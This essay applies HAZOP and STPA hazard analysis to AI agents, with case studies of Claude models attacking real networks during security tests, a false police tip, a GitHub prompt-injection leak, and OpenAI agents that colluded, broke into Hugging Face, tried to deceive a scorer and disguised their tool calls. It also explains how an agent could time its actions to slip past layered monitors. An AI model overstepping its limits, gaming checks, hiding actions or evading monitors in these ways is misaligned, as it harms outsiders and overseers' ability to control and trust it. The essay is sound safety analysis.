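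*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) uses a similar sequence for agents. A language model lists series of tool calls that a user could plausibly trigger, works out how each could end badly, and then turns them into tests. This is partly to check how much of the list existing test collections cover. One could use the calendar agent's UCAs in the same way. For example, a test for UCA-7 would make update_event fail and check whether the agent still announces the new time.

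There is some evidence that rules derived with STPA make a system safer when someone attacks it. Tetteh and colleagues gave a language model the rules they had derived for their analysis tool, then tested it with adversarial prompts they had not used when writing the rules. The rules raised the average safety score by about 80%, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no effect.

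## Why can goal-directed misbehaviour escape HAZOP and STPA?

Goal-directed misbehaviour is the only one of the five classes of failure mode where HAZOP and STPA are both weak. Suppose, for example, that the calendar agent's training rewarded short lists of conflicts, and that it tends to choose Bob's meetings to cancel because he never objects. In one month, twelve of Bob's meetings clash with other people's. Each time, the agent proposes cancelling Bob's, the user agrees, and Bob gets a prompt and accurate email. By the end of the month, Bob's project has stalled, although every tool worked, the agent read the calendar correctly, and nobody attacked it.

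Agents also overstep restrictions without having a goal of their own. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses "persistence" for cases in which its model Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A persistent agent is still pursuing its assigned task, so giving it a legitimate way to finish would usually remove its reason to misbehave, whereas an agent with an unintended goal would still have a reason.

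Goal-directed misbehaviour is hard to tell apart from persistence at a task from the outside. In its June progress report, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, scores incidents separately on how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's boundaries and on what it did to avoid detection. Persistence alone can explain a high score for overreach. It explains concealment less well, although an agent may hide a shortcut just to pass a test.

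### A harmful plan made of normal steps

A HAZOP team that examined Bob's twelve cancellations would find nothing wrong at any node. Each call to update_event makes one change to the right event with the user's agreement, and each email has the right recipient, time and content. Applying the guide word MORE to the number of changes per request doesn't reveal the problem, because there is only one change per request. The harm comes from the total number of cancellations, which has no row in the worksheet.

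A HAZOP team chooses its own nodes, so it could make a month of the agent's work a node, with the intent that changes fall roughly equally on all attendees. The guide word MORE would then produce the deviation "one attendee bears most of the changes", and a simple program could count them. Many harmful plans also need at least one step that is abnormal in itself. An agent that collects private files for its own purposes may have a plausible reason to open each one, but it has to send them somewhere, and the HAZOP covers that message.

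This reply is only partly convincing. A team that writes an intent about fairness has already thought of unfairness. The agent might instead put every moved meeting in people's lunch breaks, or favour whoever answers fastest, and the team would need a separate intent for each pattern. The last step of a plan can also look as normal as the first, as Bob's twelfth cancellation does.

### Commands that the diagram does not contain

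STPA analysts can classify only the commands they put in the control structure, and an agent may find others. Even the listed commands combine in more ways than anyone could review. An agent with ten tools has 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty calls, not counting differences in what it writes into each call. A program that checked a million sequences a second would need about three million years to check them all.

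Analysts using STPA do not need to examine the sequences, though, because they judge each command by the state of the system when the agent gives it. Suppose three yes-or-no facts describe the state well enough: whether the agent has read private data, whether it has read text from an outsider, and whether the user has approved the action. These facts give eight possible states, which combine with ten tools to give 80 cases. Every step in the 10²⁰ sequences falls into one of these cases. An analyst can judge all 80 in a day or two, and a program can track the three facts.

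The reduction works well if each tool does one thing. A command line is a single tool whose input can be any program, so one entry in the table stands for an unlimited number of actions. A browser is similar because the agent can press any button on any website, and the site's owner decides what the button does. "The agent runs a command when the command changes files outside the project folder" is a well-formed UCA, but it can be hard to tell in advance which commands will do that. The agent could also write itself a new tool or start a second agent, which would add a controller that isn't in the diagram.

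Analysts can partly avoid this problem by drawing what the agent can reach instead of which tools it has. If a sandbox permits connections to two servers, the diagram needs two arrows, whatever the agent runs inside the sandbox. The analysis then depends less on guessing what the agent might invent and more on the network configuration, which an engineer can check. However, it is difficult to identify everything the agent can reach, including things that nobody regards as a means of communication.

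### An accurate process model and a different aim

In most loss scenarios, a controller issues an unsafe command because it has a false belief or lacks feedback, and the usual remedy is better information. But in Bob's case, the agent's process model is accurate. If the designers gave it more feedback, such as a record of who had complained, it could choose its victims more reliably.

STPA does have a place for this cause. Thomas's scheme for writing scenarios starts with the case in which the controller received correct feedback but still gave the unsafe command, which a flawed decision rule can explain. An analyst can read this rule in an ordinary program and see what the program maximises, but for a language model the analyst could write only that the agent may have an unintended goal. Because the entry would not identify the goal, it would give the designers little idea of what to expect.

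Barrett and colleagues concede much of this. Their framework leaves out alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. They note that an AI controller may act on "its learned goals", but they offer no way to identify those goals. The framework also does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or arrangements with no single controller. They call it an open question whether the framework would apply to AI at least as capable as people.

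An agent's beliefs and aims are hard to separate, even after an incident with a full record. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a fictional network. The agent was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had concluded in July that Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were part of a simulation. In STPA, this is a wrong process model, and the obvious remedy is to give the agent clearer evidence that the systems are real.

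Anthropic's researchers then tested this explanation on three of the incidents. They restarted the models from points in the recorded sessions, in some cases after changing the evidence the models were given.

| Model | What it wrote during the incident | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company and part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when added clues indicated that nobody had authorised the attack |
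| An internal research model | It was on a replica of the whole internet, until it noticed its mistake and stopped | It usually carried on attacking, so the stop may have been luck |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The environment was a simulation | It carried on until the evidence of a real network was unambiguous |

A wrong belief explains Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well, and better information would have helped. It is a poor explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, because separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw single results from the session without the earlier context. Apparently the pursuit of the task had shaped the belief, so a loss scenario that starts from the belief would put the causes in the wrong order. Anthropic now says that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. It found no sign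 of a goal beyond the assigned task, which makes this an extreme case of persistence, but that was enough to make the usual remedy fail.

The best reply to this argument is that analysts can find a dangerous situation without knowing what goal an agent would pursue in it. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Analysts could have found that gap with an STPA context table. Three yes-or-no conditions (the network is real, the prompt calls it simulated, the task has a permitted solution) produce eight rows, one of which combines a real network, a prompt that calls it simulated and a task with no permitted solution. A tester could try that combination without a theory of the model's motives. However, those three conditions are much easier to pick now than they would have been beforehand.

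### Safeguards when the agent chooses the moment

A hazard analysis often ends with an estimate of how likely the safeguards are to fail. Chambers's figures for a factory vehicle showed that such an estimate can be far off when safeguards share a weakness. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* does not give one for loss of control, because there is no agreed way to divide such an event into steps, no past catastrophe to count, and no mature test of what models are inclined to do.

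Suppose a company has a filter, a second model that monitors the agent, and a human reviewer, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If the company multiplies these rates anyway, assuming that the three fail independently, it gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which means one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three.

This figure is reasonable for an agent that makes mistakes at random, but an agent that selects its actions to get a particular result can wait until all three safeguards have a gap at the same moment. The probability that this happens at least once in 1,000 occasions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. How much the agent gains from waiting depends on how well it can recognise such a moment.

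| How the agent picks its occasions | Share of harmful attempts that get past all three safeguards | Blocked attempts for each success |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | 999 |
| It recognises 90% of the unguarded occasions and mistakes 1% of the guarded ones for unguarded | About 8% | About 11 |
| It recognises every occasion correctly | 100% | 0 |

The safeguards are identical in all three rows. In the second row, 1,000 occasions include on average one unguarded occasion, which the agent recognises with a probability of 0.9, and 999 guarded ones, about 10 of which it mistakes for unguarded. It therefore makes about 10.9 attempts, of which 0.9 succeed. The company can also treat each blocked attempt as a warning. A careless agent would give hundreds of these warnings before it did any harm, but an agent with perfect judgement would give none, and the company's records would look normal.

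An agent can disable a safeguard without planning to. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads an agent's reasoning after the event. It caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. An analyst who multiplied the agent's error rate by the monitor's would have treated one shared error as two independent errors.

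Carlucci and colleagues similarly concede that FRAM assumes nobody is working against the controls. An agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. None of their four patterns requires such an agent, so the safeguards in the company they describe could weaken together through ordinary work. An agent with its own aim would then face weaker safeguards.

The calculation also suggests some defences. If the company withdraws the agent after its first blocked attempt, the agent in the second row has only about an 8% chance of success, because its first attempt has to be the right one. Unpredictable checks also help. If the reviewer decides at random after each action whether to inspect it, and inspects 90% of them, even the agent in the last row gets through only 10% of the time. It can wait until the filter and the monitor both have a gap, but it can't foresee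 which actions will be inspected. A machine with no connection to the outside world is better still, since there is no favourable moment to wait for.

### A limit that holds whatever the motive

These arguments matter most where analysts have to foresee why an agent would do harm, which much of an STPA doesn't require. For example, UCA-6, the email that reveals a private event, includes no motive because a UCA leaves out what the controller thinks.

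The agent might mention the clinic to Bob because it misjudged who could see the calendar, because text planted in an invitation told it to, or because embarrassing the user serves some aim it acquired in training. The email is equally harmful in each case. A program that hides other people's events while the agent writes, or that fills in a fixed template, keeps the clinic out of the email whatever the cause. Similarly, a boiler's relief valve opens at a set pressure no matter what heated the water.

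To set such a limit, the analysts need to know which states are unacceptable. People can usually identify these for their own calendars, but nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims. The limit has to be outside the agent, because a rule in the prompt relies on the model to follow it, and that model's aims are in doubt.

The Claude incidents support this reply. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This holds whether Mythos 5 was mistaken, reckless or insincere. Better training has helped less. In a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

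In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left the internet connection open, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves the connection open by default. Closing it makes a test less realistic, but it protects outsiders without anyone having to determine why the model acted as it did.

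A limit can also fail for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's four incidents took place in environments that were supposed to be isolated. A HAZOP team would probably have listed "no internet access" as an existing safeguard and moved on. STPA's last step also covers commands that the system does not carry out properly, which gives analysts a reason to ask how anyone would know that the connection was closed. A program that tried to reach the internet from inside each environment before every run could have shown whether it was.

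### Acts nobody listed and harms no rule can express

A program that blocks forbidden acts stops only the acts on its list. The company can instead have the program permit a few named acts and block everything else. This suits the calendar agent much better than a general-purpose assistant, which people use largely for things its designers did not list.

Other harms can't be captured by a rule about tool calls. Suppose an agent reviewing code fails to mention a serious flaw because approving more code serves some aim of its own. Its tool calls just open a file and write a comment. A program can check that the comment exists, but not whether it is candid. Similarly, the calendar agent could tell the user that Bob won't mind when he minds a great deal, even though the message uses permitted details and goes to the right person.

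STPA can still record these harms. "The agent approves the code when the code contains a serious flaw" is a sound UCA, and it covers both incompetent and dishonest reviewers. But there is no simple check to enforce it. The company would need an independent second reviewer or tests for the flaw, and both can miss it. Counting Bob's cancellations can enforce a limit on them, but only after someone notices that they need counting.

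### The GitHub leak

In the 2025 GitHub case that Doshi and colleagues cite, planted instructions led an agent to publish private files. An analyst using HAZOP could have identified this hazard at two points. Applying REVERSE to the authority of the incoming text gives text that directs the agent, and applying AS WELL AS to the content of the published text gives text that also contains private material. In STPA, the unsafe control action is that the agent publishes text when it includes material from a private repository.

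The control structure would have shown the link from private to public repositories if the analysts had drawn them as separate boxes. STPA's rules do not require this, and the natural choice is to draw GitHub as a single box, because it is one service and the agent reaches it through one set of tools. In that diagram, information leaves the box and returns to it, which looks harmless. Hindsight therefore helps most in deciding to separate the repositories. The planted instruction would have been easier to foresee, since security researchers had been writing about prompt injection for years.

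The agent served an attacker's aim here, so this is a case of hostile input rather than a goal the agent had acquired. The case is useful because the same harm also occurs without an attacker, as when the agents tested by Baek and colleagues published passwords from a private repository. The UCA describes both cases without rewording. A rule that kept private material out of public repositories would have stopped the attack, and in the second case it would have required someone to decide which files to release.

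### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of the pages had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and making destructive submissions, but not forms in general. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October.

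It would have been hard to find the false tip by applying HAZOP to the design as it stood. If the intent is to carry out example tasks on web pages, filling in a form is an example task, so the false tip is hardly a deviation. A stricter intent, such as trying out pages without affecting anyone, would have made the problem easy to find. The guide word OTHER THAN, applied to content, gives a false statement in place of a true one.

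STPA does better because the analysts would have to list "submit a form" as a command. The UCA is submitting a form when a real organisation may treat its contents as true. The analysts would also need to list a loss that concerns outsiders. Carlucci and colleagues counted only losses to the AI company, and with a similar list, the false tip would have counted only as a risk to Anthropic's reputation.

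The pages were random, so no diagram would have shown the Philadelphia police, but a box for website owners with an arrow for submitted forms would have been enough. People would think of a murder inquiry only in hindsight, but false entries on real websites were foreseeable. The instructions already banned destructive submissions, so whoever wrote them had considered part of the problem. With a row for every form submission, that person would have had to consider harmless-looking ones too.

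This case shows little sign of a goal, and it is not a clear example of persistence either, because the model met no obstacle that it had to work around. It carried out a vague task literally and with poor judgement, so model error and a lapse by the people who wrote the task explain it adequately. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups it with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Another group contains much clearer examples of persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.

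Adding forms to the list of banned acts would not have been a reliable fix. Fortune reports that Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A program that blocked submissions to any site outside a test environment would have prevented both incidents, however the model interpreted its instructions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

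In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software weakness and return a flag as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unapproved message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack that gave them access to the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

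Many of the agents had ExploitGym tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents worked out the flags within hours, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the flags alone would have been enough.

In STPA terms, the agents' false belief about the scorer was a wrong process model, but correcting it would not have stopped the cheating. If the agents had known that the scorer checked only the flag, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face and would have cheated successfully instead. The false belief explains why they chose this target, but not why they were trying to deceive the scorer.

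The most obvious UCA is that an agent sends commands to a system that belongs to someone outside the exercise. Any team analysing a test of hacking skills should have written this down, and it applies regardless of the number of agents. A second UCA is that the people running the test start a task that has no legitimate solution. Identifying this one takes more knowledge of AI agents, because an engineer from another field might expect an agent with an impossible task simply to fail.

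The board is harder to find by either method. A HAZOP team has no node to examine between two agents if the design does not connect them. The agents communicated through a shared store from which they installed software packages. The store's design intent would be that an agent downloads what it needs. Applying the guide word REVERSE to this intent gives an agent that adds something to the store, and AS WELL AS gives a download that also leaves a trace others can see. A computer security specialist might have recognised either deviation as a means of communication, but many teams would have recorded a possible malfunction of the store and moved on.

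An STPA control structure would show no arrows between the agents, because they were meant to be isolated. Checking all 1,200 agents against each other would mean checking 719,400 pairs. An analyst could instead have asked one question about each shared component, namely who can change what others read from it. But the analyst could easily have left the package store out of the diagram as background, because it sends no commands. The scorer might have been left out for the same reason, even though the agents were trying to influence it.

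The records also became less trustworthy. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, or roughly 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had disguised. The examples METR noticed were small tests, but it can't rule out better-hidden ones. STPA treats such records as feedback to the people in charge, and its security question covers outsiders who falsify feedback, but here the agents under observation falsified it. By the end of the week they also had administrator access to the package store, so a limit that OpenAI enforced there would have been within their control.

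Most of the detail comes from hindsight. Before July 2026, an analyst who predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves, assign each other work and attack another company might have struggled to get that prediction into the worksheet. OpenAI has since said that its agents had used unapproved message boards in training since May, though this account was outside the scope of METR's inquiry. A team that had seen OpenAI's training records could have drawn the missing arrow directly from that evidence.

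At the end of July, before METR's report, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) judged that both companies' incidents suggested models that stayed focused on their assigned evaluations and had no independent goals. That still seems right for the Claude models, but METR's findings make it less convincing for the OpenAI agents. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could exploit the software in the specified way, but the agents were after a passing score by any means. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, and METR reports that they recognised it as outside their task and unethical.

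Some agents also ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that others could learn from the results. Giving up a score for the group goes beyond persisting with a task, but many of these agents had little to lose because they had nearly used up their budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. All the reasoning METR read about altering transcripts concerned deceiving the scorer, not people. On this evidence, the agents had an unintended goal in a narrow sense, since they pursued the score instead of the solution and helped others do the same. There is no evidence of an aim that would have outlasted the tests.

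The evidence is also limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and could not question the main model involved. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents under investigation would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is what a hazard analyst would most need to know.
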